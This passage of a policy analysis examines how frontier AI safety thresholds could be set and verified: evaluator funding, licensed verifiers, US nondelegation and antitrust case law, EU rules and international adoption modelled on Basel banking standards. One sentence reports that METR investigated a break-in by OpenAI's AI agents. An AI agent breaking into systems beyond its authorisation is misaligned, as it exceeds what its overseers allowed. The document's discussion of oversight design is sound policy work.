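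Credit ratings also had a legal role that AI evaluations mostly lack. Financial rules treated highly rated securities as safer, so many investors bought them without examining the loans behind them. AI evaluations would have a similar role if a law allowed only approved models on the market.

Reform proved difficult once the industry was used to issuers paying for ratings. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a public board would assign rating agencies to mortgage securities and similar products. The SEC completed the study but never introduced the system, and issuers still pay for most ratings. If governments want someone other than the developer to choose AI evaluators, this would probably be easier to set up before the market matures.

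### Different money for different jobs

Nguyen and colleagues published their proposal in July 2026, nine days after Hassabis published his. Nguyen was formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. They accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work, but want to split its job into three separately funded parts.

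| Job | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications, which define "safe" and "tested" | To be decided | Only sources outside the AI industry |
| Shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks | AI companies |
| Evaluation of models | Public-interest institutions, such as RAND working with a civil rights group | Less clear, but companies would commit money for several years |

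An AI threshold would belong in the specifications, so no AI company would fund the decision about where to set it. This is affordable because writing a rule costs far less than running large tests. Neutral money may still be hard to find, since some large donors to AI safety work have also invested in AI companies. Even without funding the decision, developers could influence a threshold by building the shared tools. They would then help decide which dangers evaluators can measure, and a committee will struggle to set a limit on a danger it cannot measure.

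Nguyen and colleagues propose that AI companies fund evaluators and give them access to their models under a single multiyear agreement. A developer that disliked a result could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access. The agreement would also cover models that a company uses only internally. But the evaluator would again have a reason to please the developer when the agreement came up for renewal.

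They also want the body to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model on a single day. The body would have to say that early evaluations carry only provisional confidence.

### An independent board or a federal agency

Gaskin (2026) explains that the US Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the leaders of most independent agencies at will. It lists the SEC among these agencies. Lawfare describes an earlier ruling that struck down the double layer of job protection for PCAOB members. The president can now dismiss the commissioners of the SEC, which can in turn dismiss PCAOB members.

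Gadinis concludes that an AI agency would be an arm of the White House. He raises the same objection to a FINRA for AI that reports to a Treasury official. He would prefer that an independent board, modelled on the accounting boards, write requirements for developers and that a corps of auditors check that each company meets them. He argues that companies already have much of what this would require, including published safety policies and internal review committees, but lack an outsider to confirm that they follow their own procedures.

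The accounting board's history raises a problem for modeling an AI board on it. The accounting board became independent because the SEC withheld something the board wanted, and its standards bind companies because governments require them. An AI board would need a similar push from a public regulator, which might now answer to the president. Accounting standards also mainly govern how companies describe their finances. Setting an AI threshold would require deciding how much danger the public must accept, and the case for leaving that decision to an unelected board is much weaker.

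Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency that resembles the US aviation regulator. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the agency could block a model's release from the agency's first day, while Hassabis's body would start with voluntary reviews. The case for an agency is strongest where a developer refuses to cooperate, because a private board could only publish its objections. Voters also have some control over an agency through the president and Congress. An agency could still charge the industry. US drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and the government decides whether to approve them.

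In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) warns that officials with the discretion to act against an AI company could equally use it to protect a favourite. The paper cites two actions against Anthropic. In February the Defense Department declared the company a risk to its supply chain after the company refused certain contract terms, though a federal court blocked the move. The second was a June export-control order against the company's models.

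Wilf-Townsend proposes using private auditors with long licences and leaving the final check to a federal agency. Officials could not summarily dismiss these auditors, and the public could compare the government's account with the auditors' expert one. He does not want the auditors to be completely independent, because the public needs some control over an important industry. He also warns that a badly designed private system could be worse than a good public agency.

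Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* proposes instead that scientists measure what models can do, as far from politics as possible, and that politicians decide what to do about the results. This fits the distinction between technical questions and value judgments, but the two are hard to separate fully because someone must decide which dangers to measure first and how much uncertainty is acceptable. A president who controls the scientists' budget can influence both decisions.

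A proposal in Lawfare would have a supervisor in the Commerce Department oversee an industry-funded AI body. The supervisor would be separate from the office that develops technical standards. The proposal acknowledges that the supervisor's attitude would change with the party in power. It also says that who sits on the industry body's board may be the most consequential choice in the design, because the board would write and enforce the rules.

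### Licensed private verifiers

An independent verification organisation is a government-licensed private assessor that judges whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Several US states passed laws on such organisations or similar auditors in 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues compare these laws with the federal proposals.

| Law or bill | Who approves the verifiers | Who must use them |
|---|---|---|
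| California | Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| Connecticut | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five in a pilot | Nobody |
| Illinois | Nobody named, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Commerce Department | The largest developers, every six months |

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would hire a licensed verifier of its own choice. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier. He adds that the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a biased or careless verifier. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it.

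These protections would catch flagrant abuse but would do less about a verifier that stayed within the rules and resolved every doubt in its client's favour. A developer also has good commercial reasons to prefer the verifier that asks for the least work, and that verifier's leniency would not look like incompetence.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the factories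 cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than chimney readings.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI. A law would make companies pay into a pooled fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose the verifier, either by rotating assignments among qualified verifiers or by holding open competitions. Verifiers would submit a plan for each evaluation, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that met its technical requirements. The developer could object to a verifier over a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

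The verifier would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of its findings, and could not sell the developer advice on fixing any problems. If the developer withheld information, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer could not pass by keeping secrets. A reserve in the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the first verifier could veto.

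Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or support evaluation, so some of them might benefit from such a fund. Their design also gives the administrator great power over a small profession. The administrator would operate under the body that licenses verifiers, and a separate public body would approve its budget. If politicians controlled appointments, they could steer work towards verifiers they liked, and the fund could face the same kind of pressure that led to changes at the PCAOB.

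In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. They also recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a single body that would both accredit and fund evaluators.

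Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods before people move between AI companies and audit roles, in either direction. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, so it could improve those files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on training exams. An AI developer could gain the same advantage from leaked safety tests.

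Independent verifiers would still have to work with immature methods. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test setting. Cost is another obstacle. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents used the equivalent of $400,000 in AI services.

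Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which risks need verification, and regulators or courts to decide what follows from the results. They would treat a verifier's findings as evidence, "not verdicts". The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a larger role, because it leaves them to judge how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Two honest, competent verifiers could agree on every test result for a model but disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A developer free to choose between them could hire the one that accepted more risk, and neither verifier would have done anything to lose its licence. Congress could prevent this by requiring the Commerce Department to set the acceptable level of risk before developers choose their verifiers.

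## What courts require of private standard-setters

A developer that disliked a private verifier's judgment could hire another verifier or sue, arguing that Congress had no right to give a private company so much power. US courts have heard versions of this argument since the 1930s. They accept private bodies in principle but examine whether a public agency keeps control. Competition law separately restrains private bodies, including those with no connection to government.

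### The rule from the coal cases

In 1935 Congress tried to stabilise the coal industry by letting most of it make rules for the rest. If producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, those hours applied to every company in the scheme, and companies that stayed out faced a heavy tax. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to people with a stake in the business rather than to officials a court could presume to be disinterested.

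In 1937, Congress passed a new law that let boards of producers propose minimum coal prices, which a public commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The two cases are the basis of the private nondelegation doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* explains that this doctrine limits private actors' ability to exercise the power of Congress. A private body may help a public agency use government power if the agency supervises it and keeps the final decision.

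The Supreme Court applied the doctrine again in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. US telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that makes phone and internet service affordable, and a private company estimates the figures the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to calculate their payments. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the Court upheld the system by six votes to three because the FCC made all the decisions and used the company only for non-binding advice. The Court added that the company makes no policy and is "just doing arithmetic". The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates before they take effect.

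A private laboratory could add up a model's training compute for a regulator on the same basis. Choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is a policy judgment rather than arithmetic, so the regulator would have to make it or be free to reject the laboratory's proposal.

### FINRA and horse racing

FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of brokerage firms, sanctioned Alpine Securities in 2022 and later tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. Alpine argued that FINRA has too much government power if it is private, and that its hearings break the constitutional rules on appointing officials if it is part of the government (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024).

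In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the case, but let FINRA's hearing go ahead. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA's Enforcement Powers* explains that expulsion would have put Alpine out of business long before the SEC could act. The ruling was preliminary, and Notice & Comment's *DC Circuit Review* calls it deliberately narrow. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. The Justice Department had opposed Supreme Court review, partly because Alpine had already won on its private-delegation argument, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). FINRA's wider powers therefore remain open to challenge.

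In 2020 Congress gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's view. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against this system in 2022. Congress then let the FTC change the Authority's rules, and both the Fifth and Sixth Circuits now accept the rule-writing arrangement.

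The two courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority and its contractor can investigate people, search their property and fine them without the FTC's approval. The FTC can only review the fine afterwards. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) gives the example of a veterinarian who forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Investigators found them two weeks after the ban began. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months, and the FTC refused to hear his appeal.

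The Fifth Circuit does not consider such late review to be control. The Sixth Circuit thinks the FTC could write rules that bring every search or lawsuit under its supervision. Duncan replies that an agency cannot change a division of work that Congress wrote into the law. He adds that the SEC has much stronger powers over FINRA, and can investigate and sue on its own.

| Private body's task | Agency's control | Result in court |
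|---|---|---|
| Estimating figures for the telecommunications fund | FCC can revise them before they take effect | Upheld by the Supreme Court, 2025 |
| Writing horseracing rules | FTC approves and can change them | Upheld by the Fifth and Sixth Circuits |
| Enforcing horseracing rules | FTC reviews fines afterwards | Struck down by the Fifth Circuit, upheld by the Sixth |
| Expelling a broker at once | SEC review comes too late | Blocked for now, 2024 |

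*Consumers' Research* has not settled the disagreement. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider their horseracing decisions in light of that case, but the Sixth Circuit kept to its earlier view in December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit did the same in June 2026. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reported in July that a third appeals court had yet to rule again, that the Fifth Circuit had put its decision on hold, and that nobody was enforcing the law in Louisiana or West Virginia because of litigation. The State of Oklahoma (2026), in its request for a Supreme Court hearing, describes the law as handing federal law enforcement to a private corporation. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), filed in August, describes the Authority as proposing rules and assisting the FTC.

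The Fifth Circuit was less receptive to the horsemen's argument that the Authority put people with a financial interest in charge of their competitors. The trial judge found that the horsemen had not shown such an interest, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that there was no violation. An AI developer that objected to rivals on a review board would probably need evidence that particular members stood to gain from the board's decisions about that developer.

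A legislature could avoid the private-delegation problem by creating an AI body itself and giving the government permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Courts would then probably treat the body as part of the government. But the constitutional rules on appointing and dismissing officials would also apply, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president might be able to remove the body's leaders at will.

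### Applying the rule to an AI threshold

The proposed Standards Authority would have no government power, so the nondelegation rule would not apply to it. A developer that ignored its threshold would break no law. Mueller and Yoo count this lack of binding force among the weaknesses of private standards, but it also keeps such a body clear of the constitutional problem. Whether the rule applies could become less clear if federal agencies refused to buy any model that lacked the body's approval. A rejected developer could argue that the government had delegated its power to the body, but the government could reply that it is free to choose its suppliers.

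Hassabis's plan would eventually make a private body's tests a condition of selling frontier models in the United States. The plan would be safest in court if the Commerce Department approved each test and minimum score, could change them, and decided for itself whether to bar a model that failed. The body's results would then be advice, as in *Consumers' Research*. If a failed test automatically kept a model off the market until an official reviewed the result, the developer could cite the Alpine ruling. A large company would probably survive a few weeks' delay to one model, so its case would be weaker than Alpine's, but a start-up with a single product might have a case just as strong.

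An agency's legal control over a private standard-setter may mean little in practice. Duncan writes that the problem with the original horseracing law was that the FTC could not second-guess the rules, not that a private body proposed them. An agency with that power meets the test even if it approves every rule it receives. A Commerce Department without its own testers might do that, as the US workplace safety agency did when it copied ACGIH's chemical limits.

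Congress could also write a private body's threshold into law. If it adopted a figure of 10^26 FLOP because the body recommended it, there would be little to object to, since Congress would have chosen the number. But if the law covered every model above "the threshold that the Standards Authority publishes from time to time", the body could raise its threshold to 10^27 and free its founders' models from legal duties, and no official could stop it. Such a law would resemble the coal scheme of 1935, and a federal court would probably strike it down.

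Federal agencies avoid the problem because regulations that refer to a private standard must name a particular edition, and a later edition has no legal effect until the agency adopts it. State courts have sometimes upheld laws that follow a private standard as it changes, especially when the private body writes the standard mainly for another purpose, such as accrediting professional schools.

An AI law could require an agency to confirm each change and still keep most of the speed of automatic updates. The FTC has 60 days to decide on a proposed horseracing rule, while ISO's normal voting and comment periods take 26 weeks. Congress would have to give the agency some guidance too, because the Court in *Consumers' Research* also relied on the limits Congress had placed on the FCC. The purpose the FRONTIER Act sets for its thresholds is probably enough guidance.

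### Two antitrust cases

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that wins a private lawsuit under it can normally collect three times its losses. A standard is often an agreement among competitors, but courts usually accept standards because they help customers compare products and use them together. Two Supreme Court cases show how a standards body or its members can still be liable.

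The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that most US states had adopted by the 1970s. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel was winning customers with a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. A vice-president of the leading manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, sat on the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME about devices with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's. ASME's staff passed the letter to the same chairman, who prepared the answer. The answer, sent on ASME's letterhead, implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

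In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable for a scheme it had neither approved nor gained from. The people behind it had used the authority that ASME's name gave them, and ASME was in the best position to prevent the abuse.

An AI standards body could make the same mistake in an email. Suppose a cloud provider asks whether a small developer's model exceeds the body's capability threshold, and an engineer on loan from a leading laboratory replies that it does. The small developer could lose its customers even though nobody has voted on a rule. The body could reduce this danger by having someone with no stake in the outcome check each interpretation, and by publishing it so that the developer could object.

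*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an electrical code that the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many states and cities adopt with little change. In 1980 the association's members were due to vote on allowing plastic tubing for electrical wires. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel tubing for that purpose, worked with other steel companies to recruit 230 people to join and vote against the change. The companies paid the recruits' membership fees and expenses. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

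Allied Tube had not broken the association's rules, and it argued that US law lets companies lobby the government for rules that hurt their competitors and that the code was in effect a draft law. The Court rejected this defence because the association was not a legislature and many of its members had a financial interest in the result. Allied Tube had to compensate Indian Head, a plastic tubing maker, for sales lost through the code's influence on the market.

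An AI company can therefore ask Congress for a threshold that would burden its rivals, but it risks a lawsuit if it packs a private committee to get the same result. The case also shows that open membership can make packing easier. A body could reduce that risk by limiting each company's votes, or by stopping people who joined shortly before a meeting from voting.

A 2004 US statute gives standards bodies partial protection from antitrust liability. Courts must weigh the benefits of a body's work against any harm to competition before ruling the work illegal. If the body has told the Justice Department and the FTC what it is doing, it has to pay only actual damages. To qualify, it must be open, balance competing interests, offer an appeal and work by consensus. A closed group of three laboratories would probably not meet these conditions. Even if it did, the limit on damages would not cover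 participating companies that stood to gain from the standard.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading laboratories could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned that asking for such a waiver while lobbying for new regulation could look like "moat digging", or building barriers against competitors.

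How much the companies need a waiver depends on what they want to agree on. Two laboratories that share a method for testing a model's knowledge of biology do not restrict what either can sell. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic are already negotiating a contract to stress-test each other's commercial models, with a guarantee that neither will keep the other's data.

An agreement to delay training or releases is much riskier, because competition law is especially strict about agreements between competitors to hold back products. Safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

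Amodei therefore has a good argument for changing the law if he wants competitors to agree on a slowdown. Ferguson's concern is also reasonable, because an agreement that pauses everyone preserves the leader's advantage. Congress could limit an antitrust waiver to named safety topics, exclude agreements on prices or customers, require the companies to publish what they agree, and set an expiry date. These conditions would work well for shared tests but less well for a slowdown, because the delay itself affects competition. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but a favourable answer does not stop a rival from suing.

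### European limits on private rules

The EU's main rule on delegation comes from a 1958 judgment of the European Court of Justice, which held that a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it can supervise, but not broad freedom to make policy. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that evened out scrap metal prices. An Italian steelmaker called Meroni refused to pay its share, and the Court annulled the demand for payment. In 2014 the Court took a more flexible approach and allowed an EU financial agency to restrict certain trades, but that agency was a public body working under detailed legal conditions.

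Under *Meroni*, the Commission could probably pay a private laboratory to check whether a model's training compute had passed 10^25 FLOP, but it could not let the laboratory choose a new threshold.

Harmonised standards, which private European committees write at the Commission's request, are harder to classify. In *James Elliott* (2016) an Irish builder sued a supplier whose stone filling had swollen and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The dispute depended partly on a European standard for the stone. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission publishes a reference to it, so EU judges can interpret it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's role in requesting and supervising the work. The ruling makes it harder for the Commission to treat the AI standards as a purely private matter, as it did in its reply to Corporate Europe Observatory.

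In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because private bodies held the copyright. The Court ruled that people's interest in knowing the law outweighed this objection.

These judgments make it easier to argue that the Commission has delegated lawmaking to private committees, contrary to *Meroni*. The usual answer is that companies may ignore a harmonised standard and prove in another way that they comply with the law. This is convincing for a standard on how to count training compute, but would be less so for one that set an acceptable probability of catastrophe, because few companies would want to defend a different figure to a regulator.

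### What judges cannot decide

Courts act only when someone with a right to sue brings a case. Duncan notes that this right is ordinarily in little doubt when a law regulates the person suing, so a developer could usually challenge a strict threshold. Someone who thought the threshold too lenient would have to show a concrete injury, and a slightly higher risk of a pandemic that everyone shares might not count. Lawsuits are therefore more likely to loosen a strict AI threshold than to tighten a lenient one.

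Legal challenges can also take years. The horsemen sued in 2021, and in the summer of 2026 it was still unclear whether the Authority could lawfully enforce its own rules. AI developers would release several generations of models in that time.

US judges are reluctant to overrule technical predictions. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told them to defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". But they do check whether an agency has explained its decisions. In April 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky found the horseracing authority's formula for charging racetracks "arbitrary and capricious". The authority has since replaced it, according to FBT Gibbons.

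Such a ruling doesn't always lead to a better rule. A court overturned the 1989 US workplace limits on chemicals because the agency had not justified the limit for each substance separately. The court could not write better limits itself, so the older, more lenient ones applied again, and many chemicals had no limit at all.

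## How other countries come to accept or reject a standard

A threshold that US courts uphold has no legal force in Japan or Kenya, but it can still determine which AI models people there can use. It might affect them through trade, American control of chips and models, a government that copies it, or a treaty. How far they have consented to the threshold depends on the route.

### Four routes across a border

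A country with a large market can spread its rules without asking anyone abroad to adopt them. If developers had to pass a test before selling a model in the United States, as Demis Hassabis proposes, a French developer would probably build one model that passed and sell it everywhere, because maintaining a second version costs money. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's power to do this the "Brussels effect". The developer would have chosen to sell to Americans, but its French customers would get a model built to pass the American test without having made that choice, and their government would have had no say in the test.

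This pressure works only on developers that want American customers. TechCentral, a South African technology publication, notes that Hassabis did not explain how a US-based body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Some of those developers publish their models for anyone to download, and no authority can recall a model after that.

Countries have even less choice over a standard when another country controls the chips and models they use. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). When Washington suspended Anthropic's models in June, customers abroad lost access too. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a closed discussion among policy specialists, who said that many members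 of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains, wanted reassurance about their future access to American models.

According to Uppsala University (2026), countries that cannot build competitive AI models themselves can either adopt foreign systems and depend on whichever states control them, or hold back and risk falling behind economically and militarily. A memo from the university recommends that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. This would give them bargaining power, but it would be very expensive.

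A country that imitates a foreign rule keeps more freedom, because its lawmakers can change the rule or ignore it. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, applies its safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the US order that Trump had revoked a year earlier. Voters can hold their own government responsible for such a choice, but their consent means less if officials copy a number without examining it, as US officials did with ACGIH's chemical limits.

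A treaty requires the most explicit consent, since each government signs and usually ratifies it. But Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak country may have no practical alternative to joining.

### How an 8% ratio spread around the world

Banking standards are a well-documented precedent. The central bank governors of a group of leading industrial economies founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after a German bank failed and left foreign banks unpaid. The committee has no legal power, but its members agree on standards and are expected to implement them at home.

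In July 1988 the committee, whose members then came from 12 countries, agreed on a minimum level of capital for international banks. Capital is the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. Banks had until the end of 1992 to meet the rule:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

A $100 million loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so the bank needed $8 million of capital. A home loan had a weight of 50%, which halved the requirement. A loan to the government of a country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, needed no capital. A foreign-currency loan to most other governments needed the full $8 million, and those governments had no vote on the rule.

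The 8% figure came out of negotiation, and the committee published no calculation showing that it was the safe level. In January 1987 the American and British authorities had agreed on a common approach, so foreign banks might have to meet it to do business in New York and London. This gave Japan, whose banks had grown quickly with little capital, a strong reason to join the talks. Japan won a rule that let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, while countries outside the talks could not bargain for anything similar.

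More than 100 countries eventually adopted the Basel capital ratio. Some of the pressure to adopt it came from market access. Under a 1991 US law, a foreign bank that wanted to open an American branch had to show that its home authorities supervised it thoroughly, and the Federal Reserve compared the bank's capital with the Basel minimum.

Reputation also mattered, especially for later versions of the standards. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, a 2020 book edited by the political economist Emily Jones, examined ten countries and a West African currency union. Politicians often wanted to attract foreign investors, banks wanted to reassure regulators in countries where they hoped to expand, and officials wanted the respect of their peers abroad. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also encouraged adoption. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks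 out, had much less reason to adopt the standards and largely did not. Angola adopted rules that it did little to enforce. Case studies cannot measure how much each motive counted, but they show that a country's adoption of a standard is poor evidence that the standard suits it.

The committee admitted many more countries in 2009, after a financial crisis that had begun in its founders' banks. China, India, Brazil, South Africa and others joined, and the membership now covers 28 jurisdictions. The next rules, agreed in 2010, kept the 8% minimum but required more of it to be capital of the highest quality, and added a buffer on top. These changes responded more to failures in American and European banks than to demands from the new members. Andrew Walter, a political scientist who studied the negotiations, found that emerging countries still took little part in them.

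New members did get some changes. Australia had too little government debt for its banks to hold the safe assets that a new rule required, so the committee allowed an alternative. Members did not always comply with the standards, even when they had helped found the committee. Its own reviewers rated China's capital rules "compliant" in 2013 but rated the EU's "materially non-compliant" in 2014, although several EU countries were founders.

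The 1988 Basel Accord only partly supports starting with a small group of countries for AI. The Basel group included Japan, the main competitor of the US and the UK, the two countries that had pushed for the rule. A US-led AI body without China would exclude the main competitor, and countries that disliked the body's threshold could buy Chinese models instead.

### Six principles for an international standard

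In 2000 a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted six principles for developing international standards. They matter because WTO members must base their technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that departs from an international standard may have to defend its decision in a trade dispute, but it has no such duty when it departs from a purely American one.

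The table applies the principles to a US-led body that invites foreign experts but gives foreign countries no votes.

| Principle | What it asks for | How the US-led body would do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published plans and drafts, with time to comment | Could pass, though secret tests and quarterly changes would make it harder |
| Openness | Membership open on equal terms to bodies from all WTO members, at every stage | Fails, because foreigners can attend but not join |
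| Impartiality and consensus | No favour to one country or supplier, and an effort to reconcile all views | Fails, because Americans alone decide |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Standards that meet real needs, follow the science and do not distort markets | Could pass, helped by access to the leading developers |
| Coherence | No duplication of other international standards | Depends on whether it works with ISO, the IEC and others |
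| Development dimension | Practical help for developing countries to take part | Fails unless it funds their experts and gives them a real role |

Foreign experts could still improve the body's work. A Kenyan specialist might show that a safety test misses dangerous requests in Swahili, and the Americans would have good reason to fix the test. But if the same specialist thought the body was accepting too much risk, the objection might have no effect unless the specialist had a vote.

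In a 2012 WTO dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, Mexico argued that the United States should have based its labelling rules on a standard from an international dolphin conservation agreement. The WTO's appeal judges held that this was not an international standard for WTO purposes, because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation. The United States won that point, but other governments could use the same reasoning against a US-led AI body.

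The six principles are of limited use for AI thresholds. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, which falls under a separate WTO agreement, though that agreement also refers to organisations open to all members. Governments can also invoke national security exceptions. And a body could meet all six principles and still set the wrong threshold, because they concern how a body works and offer little guidance on how much danger people should accept.

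### The case for starting in Washington

At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Hassabis told the leaders that the world needed a US-led standards body working closely with other democracies. In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a US-led international forum, according to TechCentral. Stan adds that OpenAI has asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves.

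The practical case for a US-led standard is strong, but it mainly supports the United States starting early. It does not explain why other countries should have no vote later. Most leading developers are American, so a US body could examine their models under one legal system, and a US law could bind them without waiting for foreign parliaments. One set of tests would also spare developers from repeating the same work in every market.

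Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the G7 should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. Google and Meta help fund Brookings, but Wheeler's conditions go against what he believes the companies would prefer, a process limited to technical issues.

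Wheeler's precedents are the Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force. The G7 created the task force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it blacklists countries that do not comply. Wheeler wrongly dates the Basel Committee to the years after the 2008 crisis, but it was founded in 1974. The mistake matters because the committee's earlier history shows how a club can spread its rules for two decades without giving outsiders a vote. Wheeler was also writing mainly about competition, such as fair access to computing power, so his argument needs adapting to safety limits. Enforcement would strengthen a threshold's effects, whether good or bad, and a bad threshold would particularly harm countries that had no part in setting it.

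TechCentral gives the view from South Africa, which uses frontier models but does not build them. No African government would have a say in Hassabis's body, even though it would help decide which models reached African markets. A more orderly procedure in Washington would spare these countries another sudden shutdown, but they would still depend on US permission.

### Other governments' plans

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement at the United Nations, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 18 other countries and the European Commission signed at once. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to coordinate common standards. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene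 states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement does not propose giving this institution the power to stop a developer.

The number of signatories had risen to 21 by the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore signed because risks that cross borders need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

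Britain, France and Japan joined a different statement on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also committed to having mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training.

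The declaration sets no threshold but refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which would let a government accept another country's test without handing over its authority. If the foreign body later weakened its limit, the government could withdraw its recognition. This gives a small country a workable way to consent to a foreign standard, provided it has enough experts to notice if the standard is weakened.

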